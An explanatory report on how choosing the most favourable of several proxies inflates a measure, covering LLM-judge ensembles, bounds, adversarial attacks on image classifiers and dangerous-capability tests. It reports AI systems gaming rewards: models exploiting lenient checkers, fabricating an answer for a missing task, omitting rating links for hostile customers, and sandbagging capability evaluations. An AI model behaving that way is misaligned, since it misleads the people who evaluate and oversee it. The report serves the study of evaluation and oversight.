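# Gaming a measure by choosing among several proxies for the same quantity

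## Targets, proxies and the rule that combines them

People often want to know things they cannot measure directly, such as how good an answer is, how well a school teaches, or how much a car will pollute over its life. They instead measure something that tends to vary with the quantity they care about, and they often use several such measures because each has flaws. A rule then has to combine the numbers into one. Under some rules, only the most favourable number counts. The same thing can happen without a written rule, for instance when a company runs five tests and publishes only the best result.

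The rest of this report uses one example. A company trains a language model to answer questions. Three automated judges (A, B and C) each score every answer from 1 to 10, and the highest of the three becomes the answer's score. That score is the model's reward, the number that training pushes up. If A gives an answer 6, B gives it 5 and C gives it 9, the answer's score is 9.

Panels of this kind exist, though they usually don't take the maximum score. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models on 300 patient records. This required over 10,000 evaluations, more than a panel of human experts could feasibly do, so three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored the outputs. The study used the mean of their scores. The median had no clear advantage because the three mostly agreed.

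The *target* is the quantity one cares about and cannot measure directly, here the quality of the answer. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for it, here the score from one judge. The *measure* is the single number or verdict that has consequences, here the 9. An *optimiser* is any process or person that changes behaviour, or picks among options, to improve the measure, such as the training process or a manager with a bonus at stake. A *judge* is any automated scorer of answers. It is either a *reward model*, which developers train to predict human preference, or a general language model instructed to grade. An *ensemble* is a group of judges whose scores combine into one number. Some proxies are *bounds*, numbers that the target supposedly does not exceed (upper bounds) or fall below (lower bounds).

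In symbols, let $q(a)$ be the target value of an answer $a$ and let $p_1(a), \dots, p_k(a)$ be the $k$ proxies. The measure is

$$M(a) = f\big(p_1(a), \dots, p_k(a)\big),$$

where $f$ is the combining rule. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, write the score of a panel in essentially this form. Their panel of three smaller models agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 alone did on all three of their single-step question-answering datasets, so there are decent reasons to use several judges in the first place.

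Each proxy equals the target plus an error, $p_i(a) = q(a) + e_i(a)$. If the answer above deserves a 6, the errors are 0, −1 and +3. Nobody can compute these errors, because nobody observes $q$. Treating them as independent is a convenient simplification, and a large one for language-model judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. When all the proxies have the same error on the same case, it is called a *shared error*, and comparing the proxies does not reveal it.

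### The combining rules

A *favourable* value is one that is good for the party being measured, whether or not it is accurate or good for the public. High values are favourable for a quality score, and low values are favourable for a measure of emissions or danger. A *best-of rule* takes the most favourable of the proxies, and a *worst-of rule* takes the least favourable. A best-of rule therefore takes the maximum for quality scores and the minimum for measures of emissions or danger, while a worst-of rule does the reverse.

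| Rule | Quality (high is favourable) | Emissions or danger (low is favourable) | Result for judges' scores of 6, 5 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of | $\max_i p_i$ | $\min_i p_i$ | 9 |
| Worst-of | $\min_i p_i$ | $\max_i p_i$ | 5 |
| Average | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i$ | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i$ | 6.67 |
| Median | middle value | middle value | 6 |

The best-of rule is $s \cdot \max_i (s\,p_i)$, where $s = 1$ if high values are favourable and $s = -1$ if low values are. The sign is easy to get wrong. For example, an instruction to "use the highest figure" is lenient towards a school reporting test results but strict towards a factory reporting emissions.

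The rules differ in how much one judge's error affects the measure. Suppose C's 9 should have been a 6. Correcting it lowers the best-of score by three points and the average by one, but doesn't change the median. The median can still shift if two of the three judges err in the same direction, and the worst-of score includes the error of whichever judge is too harsh.

When each verdict is a pass (1) or a fail (0), the maximum is "or" (one pass is enough), the minimum is "and" (every verdict must be a pass), and the median of an odd number of verdicts is a majority vote. Educational testing has older terms for such rules. *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems* (McBee, Peters and Waterman, 2014) compares conjunctive ("and"), disjunctive ("or") and compensatory ("mean") rules for admitting children to programmes for the gifted. With the same tests and cut-offs, the "or" rule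 always admits at least as many children as the "and" rule. Terms in the AI literature are less settled. Verga and colleagues apply "max voting" to verdicts of correct or incorrect, and they appear to mean the majority, not the maximum.

These rules can also be combined. *JudgeBlender* (2024) takes a majority vote over relevance grades from 0 to 3 and tries several ways of breaking ties, including the maximum, minimum and average of the tied grades. With the maximum, a best-of rule applies only when the vote is tied. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of reward-model ensembles, includes a rule that subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean, which penalises disagreement. For scores of 6, 5 and 9, this gives about 4.97 (dividing by $k$ in the standard deviation), slightly below the worst-of score of 5.

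People usually choose a best-of rule because the proxies miss good work more often than they pass bad work. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from training models on mathematics, where hand-written programs check whether a model's answer matches the known solution. An answer that these programs pass is almost certainly right, but they rejected on average 14% of correct answers, often because of an unfamiliar format ("180 minutes" where the solution has "3 hours"). Huang and colleagues therefore added a language model as a second checker and consulted it only after a rejection. This combines the two checkers with an "or", since a pass from either one counts.

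With an off-the-shelf language model as the second checker, the trained model averaged 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the program alone. Huang and colleagues then tried second checkers that were fine-tuned for the job and more accurate on a fixed set of answers. In some of these runs, the model in training found patterns that made the checker pass wrong answers. Both experiments accepted an answer if either checker passed it, but they differed in how easily a model could fool the more lenient checker. A best-of rule rewards an optimiser for concentrating on whichever proxy is easiest to raise.

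### Where the choice sits

Under the rule described so far, the highest of the three scores counts automatically, so the measured party does not have to choose one. Everyone can see that the rule is lenient, and anyone with the three scores can recompute the measure under a different rule.

The measured party can also choose before it acts. In the running case, if the company learned that it could submit its answers to one judge of its choice, it would pick C if C had a reputation for generosity. It could also pick the *harness*, the software that sets a model's prompts, memory and tools during a test. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives a school example. High-school grades correlate with success at college, but students who take easier classes get higher grades, so a college that selects on grades may be selecting students who care more about grades than about learning.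 The measured party can also prepare for the test it has picked.

The company can also choose a judge after seeing the results. It runs all three, gets scores of 6, 5 and 9, and publishes only the 9. An explicit best-of rule would give the same number, but here readers don't know about the 6 and the 5. Sometimes the person who chooses is not the one being measured. Manheim describes firms where promotions officially depend on metrics but managers apply the metrics selectively, which lets them justify decisions they made on other grounds.

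A company that chooses a judge knowing only the judges' average behaviour can get $\max_i E[p_i]$, the expected score from the most generous judge. A company that chooses after seeing the scores gets $E[\max_i p_i]$, which is never smaller and is larger whenever the judges' ranking varies from case to case. If every judge is right on average, the whole difference is overstatement. This is a *selection effect*, because it comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores and doesn't require any change in the answers.

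The boundary between early and late is blurry, because the measured party may know something about a result before it exists. A salesman who decides which customers receive a satisfaction survey hasn't seen any ratings yet, but he knows which customers seemed happy.

### Gaming and deceit

When behaviour does change, this is usually called *specification gaming*. In *Specification gaming*, an overview from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of stacking the blocks, which is hard, the arm collected the reward by turning the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face. Krakovna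 and colleagues attribute the fault to the specification, not to the learning algorithm, which worked as intended.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) keeps that view and distinguishes two overlapping kinds of case. In the first, the scoring is flawed, so behaviour that is valid under the rules misses the point, as when an answer is full of confident phrasing, which C overrates. In the second, the agent bypasses the task through a hole in the environment, as when an answer crashes C's grading program and leaves a default score of 10. Under a best-of rule, either is enough to determine the combined score, whatever scores A and B give.

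Neither need involve a false statement. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something that its users did not intend, and every frontier model they tested did so at least some of the time in most of them. Two of the settings make a useful pair:

- In one, the model handles customer service and has instructions to share a link at the end of each conversation so that the customer can rate it. Some simulated customers are friendly and some are belligerent. Gaming here means leaving out the link more often for the belligerent ones. Every rating that comes in is genuine, and the average is still misleading.
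- In the other, the model has to complete a list of data-entry tasks, and the file describing one of them is empty. The model knows that the grading code checks only loosely, for an answer to every task in the right format. Gaming here means making up an answer, such as a summary of an article that the model has never seen, without mentioning that anything was missing.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count both as specification gaming, since their definition requires just that an action be unintended and score highly. Of the two, only the invented summary is also deceit. An auditor who verifies each reported figure will catch a fabricated one but will pass the company that publishes C's 9, because C really did give a 9 and will probably give it again. To catch that company, the auditor needs the list of judges it ran and the rule it used to choose the headline score. If the company claims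 that it ran only C, it is lying, but it can mislead readers just as badly by not saying which judges it ran.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The general principle here is *Goodhart's law*, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy: a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Manheim credits the more familiar wording to Mary Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is the number people are told to hit, while in this report the target is what they wanted all along.

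*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the target, from a strong version, in which it harms the target. The paper proves that which version holds depends on how often very large discrepancies between proxy and target occur (the tail of the discrepancy's distribution). Both versions describe *over-optimisation*, the stage at which the proxy still rises while the target stalls or falls.

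*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant model a single metric and mention only briefly that several metrics behave similarly, so what follows about choosing among proxies is an inference from their models rather than one of their results.

Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If the metric is the goal plus a random error, cases with a very high metric tend to have both a high goal value and a lucky error, so the goal falls short of the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable with any inexact metric. A best-of rule makes it worse, because each answer gets $k$ chances at a lucky error and the rule keeps the luckiest. Independent errors are an advantage when averaging but a disadvantage here, since three judges who always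 made identical errors would do no more damage than one.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this form harder to anticipate than the regressional one, since behaviour can change sharply with little warning. Suppose C is reliable on answers of ordinary length but badly overrates very long ones. Under a best-of rule, C's error alone can push training towards very long answers, whereas under the median a second judge would also have to overrate them. The best-of rule therefore makes extremal Goodhart worse too, provided that the judges fail on different kinds of answer.

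Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes to raise a metric by means other than improving the goal, as when a teacher trains students in test-taking technique. Picking the highest of three finished scores is not an intervention, so it does not by itself add to this form of Goodhart. It does make interventions easier, because a trick now has to work on only one judge.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly apocryphal story of colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill. The breeders had to manipulate the proxy, but a party that is allowed to choose its proxy can often skip that step. This is easiest after the results are in, when the party no longer has to guess which judge will give it a high score. A written best-of rule gives everyone the same advantage, including parties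 who were not trying to exploit the rule.

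## When the most favourable of several bounds can be trusted

In the mathematics case above, the hand-written checker almost never passed a wrong answer. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the checker's score is therefore almost always a lower bound on the true score. With two such checkers, Huang and colleagues could have accepted any answer that either one passed, with almost no risk of accepting a wrong one.

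Let $L_1, \dots, L_k$ be lower bounds on the target $q$, so that $L_i \le q$ for every $i$.

1. The highest of them, $\max_i L_i$, is itself one of the $L_i$, so it cannot exceed $q$ and is a valid lower bound.
2. It is at least as high as each of the others, so no bound in the set is tighter.

The same argument shows that the lowest of several valid upper bounds is also valid, and is the tightest in the set. Adding a useless bound, such as "the quality is at least 0", does no harm. A party can compute a thousand bounds and publish only the best, and the published bound is still true. In this sense nobody can game a best-of rule over true bounds, because the only way to improve the published bound is to prove something stronger. A higher bound doesn't show that the target itself is higher, though, since the party may just have worked harder on the proof.

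Mathematicians routinely rely on this. For example, one problem asks how many edges a graph (a set of points with lines joining some of them) can have on 50 points if it contains no triangles and no cycles of length four. Anyone who produces such a graph with 150 edges has proved that the maximum is at least 150, however many attempts failed first. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to introduce AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and rewrites search programs and separate code scores what the programs find. A single program may try millions of constructions, and it gets the score of the best one. On 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

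That is a best-of rule on a huge scale, and it is safe only if the scoring code accepts only valid constructions. In the graph problem, the optimum is the Hoffman–Singleton graph, which has 175 edges. A typical search scores each graph by its number of edges minus a penalty for every forbidden triangle or four-cycle. If the penalty is too small, a graph that breaks the rules can score above 175, so this score is not a bound. Georgiev and colleagues ran into a version of this problem, which they call the "cheating phenomenon". When a verifier checked the constraints only approximately, the search found constructions that exploited the approximation. If the check is loose, running more searches makes a false record more likely.

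### Bounds that rest on assumptions

Outside mathematics, a bound usually holds only under some assumption, which makes it a *conditional bound*. Suppose the company in the running case claims that an answer deserves at least 6 if judge A never overrates, at least 5 if judge B never overrates, and at least 9 if judge C never overrates. If the answer really deserves a 6, the third bound is false and the other two are true. The best-of bound (9) is false and the worst-of bound (5) is true. In general,

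$$\max_i L_i > q \iff \text{at least one } L_i > q, \qquad \min_i L_i > q \iff \text{every } L_i > q.$$

So the best-of bound is false if any of the bounds is false, while the worst-of bound is false only if all of them are. A bound can still be true when its assumption fails (judge A may overrate some answers but not this one). But anyone who adopts a best-of rule before seeing the numbers has to trust every assumption, since the most favourable bound could depend on any of them.

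The worst-of rule is safer but can be nearly useless, because a single very loose bound determines the result. An intermediate option is to use the second-highest lower bound, which is valid as long as no more than one bound in the set is false. The third-highest is valid as long as no more than two are false, and so on. With three bounds, the second-highest is the median, which is 6 here.

Statistical bounds have a stated chance of failure, so we can calculate how quickly the risk grows with the number of bounds. A 95% lower bound comes from a procedure that gives a true bound 95% of the time. If $k$ such bounds fail independently, at least one fails with probability $1 - 0.95^k$, and all fail with probability $0.05^k$.

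| Number of 95% bounds | Chance that the best-of bound fails | Chance that the worst-of bound fails | Confidence each bound needs for a 95% best-of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 22.6% | about 3 in 10 million | 99% |
| 10 | 40.1% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 99.5% |

The last column gives the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted 5% risk equally among the bounds. It doesn't require independence, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The corrected bounds are looser. With normally distributed errors, a 95% lower bound lies 1.64 standard errors below the estimate, a 99% bound 2.33 and a 99.5% bound 2.58. The correction also has to count every bound computed, including the unpublished ones. A company that computes ten 95% bounds and publishes the highest, still labelled "95%", may be wrong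 40% of the time.

The figures in the worst-of column are far too optimistic for most real cases, since bounds tend to fail for the same reasons. If five bounds all depend on the same faulty instrument, they fail together, so the best-of and worst-of bounds both fail 5% of the time. Shared errors therefore help the best-of rule and hurt the worst-of rule. The best-of rule is least reliable when the failures never overlap, which gives a 25% chance of failure for five bounds.

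### Bounds that come from samples

Economists have studied a harder version of the problem, in which each bound is an estimate. Suppose they want to know what share of people would find work if everyone attended a training programme. In the north, 80% of people attended, and 45% of the population both attended and found work. Nobody knows how many of the other 20% would have found work if they had attended, so the share could be anywhere from 45% (none of them) to 65% (all of them). In the south, 70% attended and 50% both attended and found work, which gives a range of 50% to 80%. If the share is the same in both regions, it must lie in both ranges, so it is between 50% and 65%.

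Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, study ranges of this kind. In their notation the target $\theta^*$ lies between $\theta^l(v)$ and $\theta^u(v)$ for every value of $v$ (here the region), so

$$\sup_v \theta^l(v) \;\le\; \theta^* \;\le\; \inf_v \theta^u(v),$$

where sup and inf are the maximum and minimum when there are finitely many regions. This applies a best-of rule to both ends, and it depends on the assumption that the regions share one value of $\theta^*$. Sometimes the numbers reveal that the assumption is false: if the highest lower bound exceeds the lowest upper bound, no single value can satisfy them all. Ranges that do overlap don't prove the assumption true.

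In practice the researcher has only a sample from each region, so each $\theta^u(v)$ is an estimate $\hat\theta^u(v)$ with some sampling error. The obvious method is to take the lowest of the estimated upper bounds. But even if every estimate is right on average,

$$E\big[\min_v \hat\theta^u(v)\big] \;\le\; \min_v \theta^u(v),$$

because the minimum tends to pick out a region whose estimate came out too low by chance. Suppose there are twenty regions and the true upper bound is 65% in each. Some samples will give less than 65%, and the plain method reports the lowest of them. At the other end, the highest estimated lower bound tends to be too high. The reported range is therefore too narrow, by an amount that grows with the noise and usually with the number of regions. This is the selection effect again. The true bounds are valid, but the plain method compares estimates of them, and the proof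 doesn't cover estimates.

Noisy estimates cause most of the damage, since they vary the most and so are more likely to come out lowest. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore penalise each estimate for its imprecision *before* taking the minimum:

$$\hat\theta_0(p) = \inf_v \big[\hat\theta^u(v) + k(p)\, s(v)\big],$$

where $s(v)$ is the standard error of the estimate at $v$ and $k(p)$ is a critical value. Suppose one region gives an upper bound of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.01, and another gives 0.66 with a standard error of 0.05. The plain method reports 0.66. For 95% confidence with two independent, normally distributed estimates, $k$ is about 1.95, which turns the two figures into 0.72 and 0.76. The corrected upper bound is 0.72, and it comes from the region with the more precise estimate.

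The method first discards the points where the estimated upper bound is so high that they almost certainly aren't the minimum, since keeping them would make $k(p)$ needlessly large. It then finds $k(p)$ by simulating how many standard errors the estimates are likely to stray at the worst remaining point. With $p = 0.95$, the result is the end of a confidence interval. With $p = 0.5$, it is a corrected estimate that, in large samples, is at or above the true bound at least half the time. The guarantee is only "at least half" because a fully unbiased estimator is impossible here in general, a result that Chernozhukov and colleagues credit to Hirano and Porter.

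The correction mattered in their example, which used American survey data to put an upper bound on a probability of high wages among college graduates. The uncorrected estimate was lowest among people with very high aptitude-test scores, where it was also least precise. After the correction, the minimum was at quite a different score. The method corrects only for sampling error, not for false assumptions. If the north and the south differ, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be wrong.

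### Which number is the sound one

When every number really is a bound, the tightest one is the most informative. Whether it is also the most favourable depends on whether the numbers are upper or lower bounds and whether the measured party wants a high or low value.

| Target | Favourable value | Each attempt gives | Sound choice | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest graph of a given kind | high | a lower bound | the highest | best-of |
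| Robustness of a classifier | high | an upper bound | the lowest | worst-of |
| Dangerous capability of a model | low | a lower bound | the highest | worst-of |

In the first row, the result looks worse if the party searches lazily or has bad luck, so the party has good reason to search hard. In the other two rows, a weak attempt makes the party look better.

### Attacks on image classifiers

An *adversarial example* is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered very slightly so that a model misclassifies it. A model's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every alteration up to a given size. Nobody can try every alteration, so researchers run an attack, which is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. Finding one proves that the model isn't robust on that image, but an attack may miss examples that a better attack would find.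 Accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the lowest result over all attacks is still a valid bound and the closest to the true value.

Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the model's error changes as each pixel changes. A defence can defeat such an attack by making the gradient useless, without making the model more robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for such defences in nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They included papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but left out those with a mathematical guarantee.

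Seven of the nine defences relied on spoiling the gradient, and Athalye and colleagues had a way round each type:

- Some defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Here the attack ran the model as normal but substituted a smooth approximation for that step when it computed the gradient.
- Some altered the image at random before classifying it. Here the attack averaged the gradient over many random alterations.
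- Some ran a long chain of computation in which the gradient shrank to nothing or blew up. Here the attack either approximated the chain or rewrote the problem so that it no longer had to differentiate through it.

These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while keeping alterations to the images within the limits set in each paper. The reported accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it, fell from 46% to 9%. The accuracy of another defence, which randomly resized and padded images, fell from 32.8% to 0%. Its designers had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible.

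Nothing suggests that the original figures were false. If an attack left 46% of the images correctly classified, then 46% was a true upper bound on the defence's robustness. The mistake was to treat a loose upper bound as an estimate. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas its designer has to show that no attack can work.

They also recommend taking the best attack separately for each image. Suppose one attack fools a model on 50 of 100 images, and a second attack fools it on the other 50. The model's accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but it isn't robust on any of the 100 images. Choosing case by case is sound here because anyone can check each success by running the model on the altered image. In the previous section, choosing the highest score case by case inflated the result because each score contained noise.

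*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) turned this into a standard procedure called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are improved versions of the usual gradient method, a third looks for the smallest alteration that changes the classification, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients. The settings are fixed, so a defence's designer cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly.

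On 49 models from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in every case but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points in 13 cases, and 30 points in eight of those. One model with a claimed robust accuracy of 66.9% shows why using different attacks mattered. Run separately, the four attacks gave accuracies of 69.6%, 29.7%, 29.1% and 66.8%, and together they gave 26.9%. A designer who ran only the first or the last attack would have reported more than double the combined figure.

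Upper bounds alone cannot show how much lower the true accuracy might be, but sometimes there is a lower bound too. One of the 49 models, trained on handwritten digits, had a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack lowered the upper bound to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points. This is much better evidence than an attack result alone, but when Croce and Hein wrote, such proofs were not yet competitive for large alterations on harder image sets.

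### What later practice added

According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench also lists the best known accuracy for each defence, which a stronger attack could lower.

The choice of attack still makes a big difference. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the same training method scored 51.31% under a common gradient attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Researchers can have honest reasons to use a weaker attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, used one because AutoAttack reduced nearly every model without special training to below 10% accuracy, which made them hard to tell apart. That is reasonable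 for ranking models, as long as nobody reads the higher scores as the models' actual robustness.

A fixed set of attacks can also miss a defence's weaknesses even when nobody designed the defence to evade them. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) examined a defence that combines predictions from several resolutions and several layers of a network. Under AutoAttack, it kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a common set of small images. They then designed an attack for this particular defence. They replaced its unusual way of combining predictions with a simple average, found image alterations that fooled the simplified model, and refined them on the real one. They first reported an accuracy of about 4% under this attack, but later found a bug in it and corrected the figure to about 11%.

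The defence still fails, but the correction shows that an attack result is an upper bound only if the attack obeys the rules and the evaluation code is right. A bug can make the bound too low, and a rule that keeps the lowest result will then keep the buggy one. The assumptions about the images can fail too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached a then-record 73.71% under AutoAttack and showed people the altered images that its model still got wrong. People also misclassified many of these images. Some alterations within the permitted size had apparently changed what the image showed, so the model was arguably not wrong about those images. An attack result is therefore an upper bound on robustness in the everyday sense only if the alterations don't change what the images show.

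Researchers have also tried to detect when an attack was too weak. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs, such as a random search finding examples that a gradient attack misses. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that a defence can pass all five checks even when its apparent robustness comes from a spoiled gradient. A more direct approach is to test the attack on a model with a known weakness. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer of the defended model so that every image had a damaging alteration nearby, then ran the original evaluation's attack on it. A strong enough attack would have succeeded every time, but this one passed only 60% of the tests.

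Automating the search for better attacks has had mixed results. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), the best language-model agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises but only 9 of 51 from real research code. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the second figure is probably out of date. The agent's failure to break the other 42 defences didn't show that they were robust, because a failed attack doesn't lower the upper bound on a defence's robustness.

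### Tests of dangerous capability

Developers test whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack to decide which safeguards it needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes such tests as a common trigger for safety plans. Testers can try to draw out the ability with a better prompt, more tools or extra training. A success shows that the model can do at least that much, while a failure may only mean that the attempt was poor. Each result is therefore a lower bound on capability, and developers can trust the highest one.

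Suppose a safety plan applies once a model can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 20% with a plain prompt, 45% with a better harness, and 60% after fine-tuning on similar tasks. The plan should apply because the model has solved 60%, but averaging the three results would give about 42% and fall short of the threshold. A developer that stops after the second attempt can accurately report 45%, avoid the extra safeguards, and save money on testing. A tight deadline can have the same effect, even if the developer has no bad intentions.

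The model itself may also hold back, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that such underperformance distorts decisions about deployment and governance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested how easily it can go undetected. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team tried to identify which ones were concealing ability. In the first phase, the blue team read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity, but misclassified four of the five.

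Methods of drawing out a model's abilities can also be tested on a planted weakness. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes how researchers have built "password-locked" models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a certain password. The researchers know what such a model can do, so they can check whether a method recovers the ability without the password. This can expose a weak method, but success on a planted lock doesn't guarantee success on a model whose abilities are hidden in some other way. There also seems to be no counterpart to the proof for the handwritten-digit model. Such a proof would have to show that no prompt, tool or further training could raise a model's score.

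The highest result can also be too high to be a lower bound, because the model may have seen the answers in training or a faulty grader may have passed bad work. Keeping the best result for each task is unsound when a model can easily succeed by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random will be right at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. But a working exploit is hard to produce by luck, so one success in ten attempts shows that the model can do it at least sometimes.

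### A test for the reader

Someone with several numbers for the same quantity can ask, for each number, what would have to go wrong for the true value to lie on the other side of it.

- If only a mistake in a proof or an exact check could do that, the number is a bound. Take the tightest one, whoever chose it and however many others they discarded.
- If a particular assumption would have to fail, the number is a conditional bound. The tightest one is safe only if every assumption holds, so find out what the assumptions are and how many bounds the party computed. With a statistical bound, check that its confidence level allows for that number.
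- If ordinary error could put the target on either side, the number is only an estimate. Being the highest doesn't make it more reliable.

The three judges' scores of 6, 5 and 9 are estimates, because each judge overrates some answers and underrates others. A company that defends the 9 by claiming to have "shown" that the answer is at least that good is treating an estimate as a lower bound.

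## How picking the highest score overstates it

Suppose an answer deserves a 6 and three judges score it. Each judge gives it a 6 on average, with errors that have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1.5 points. The highest of the three scores averages about 7.3, even though the answer is no better and nobody has tampered with a judge. The extra 1.3 points is the selection effect, and its size depends on how many scores there are, how noisy they are, and how much of their error the judges share.

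### The highest of several errors

Start with independent errors from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The larger of two errors $a$ and $b$ is

$$\max(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{|a-b|}{2}.$$

The first term averages 0 and the second averages $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56$. So the larger error averages 0.56, although each error averages 0.

For $k$ errors, let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that one error lies below $x$, and let $\varphi(x)$ be the density of the bell curve at $x$. All $k$ errors lie below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^k$, so the expected highest error is

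$$m_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, k\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{k-1}\, dx.$$

If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of 1, the overstatement is $\sigma m_k$. With three judges and $\sigma = 1.5$, that is $1.5 \times 0.85 \approx 1.3$.

The errors may also be correlated. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, each error can be written as $e_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_i$, where $c$ is common to all the judges and the $u_i$ are independent. Picking the highest score therefore selects only among the $u_i$, so the expected highest error is $\sqrt{1-\rho}\, m_k$.

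| Number of scores | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |

The overstatement grows quickly over the first few tries and then very slowly. Three tries produce over 40% of the inflation that 27 tries do, and going from 10 tries to 100 adds only about one standard deviation. A rule that limits a company to ten tries therefore removes less of the problem than one might expect. The same arithmetic applies if a developer tries several harnesses and reports the best run.

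Correlation between the judges' errors shrinks the selection effect a lot, but the errors they share remain. If all the judges overrate an answer by two points, the highest score is two points too high even though selecting it added no error.

None of this depends on the bell curve. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, prove that the highest of $N$ independent scores from a common distribution $F$ exceeds an ordinary score on average by

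$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - F(x)^N\big)\,dx.$$

The overstatement is positive whenever the scores vary at all, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. The shape of the distribution affects only its size.

### The optimizer's curse

Picking the highest score also overstates quality when a single judge scores many answers, not only when several judges score one. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper of that title. They were writing about decision analysis, where a firm estimates the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the firm should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate.

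Let $p_i$ be the score of candidate $i$ and $q_i$ its true quality, with $E[p_i] = q_i$. Let $W$ be the candidate with the highest score and $b$ the candidate with the highest true quality.

1. The winner's score is at least as high as the score of $b$, so $E[p_W] \ge E[p_b]$.
2. The score of $b$ is right on average, so $E[p_b] = q_b$.
3. No candidate is better than $b$, so $q_b \ge E[q_W]$.

Together these give $E[p_W] \ge E[q_W]$. The two sides are equal only if the best candidate always wins or ties with the winner. The curse is therefore small when one candidate is far ahead of the rest, and worst when many candidates are close together, because luck then often determines the winner.

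Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the scores, one has some idea of how much quality varies. If it is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the score adds a normal error with variance $\sigma^2$, then the best estimate of quality is

$$E[q \mid p] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(p - \mu).$$

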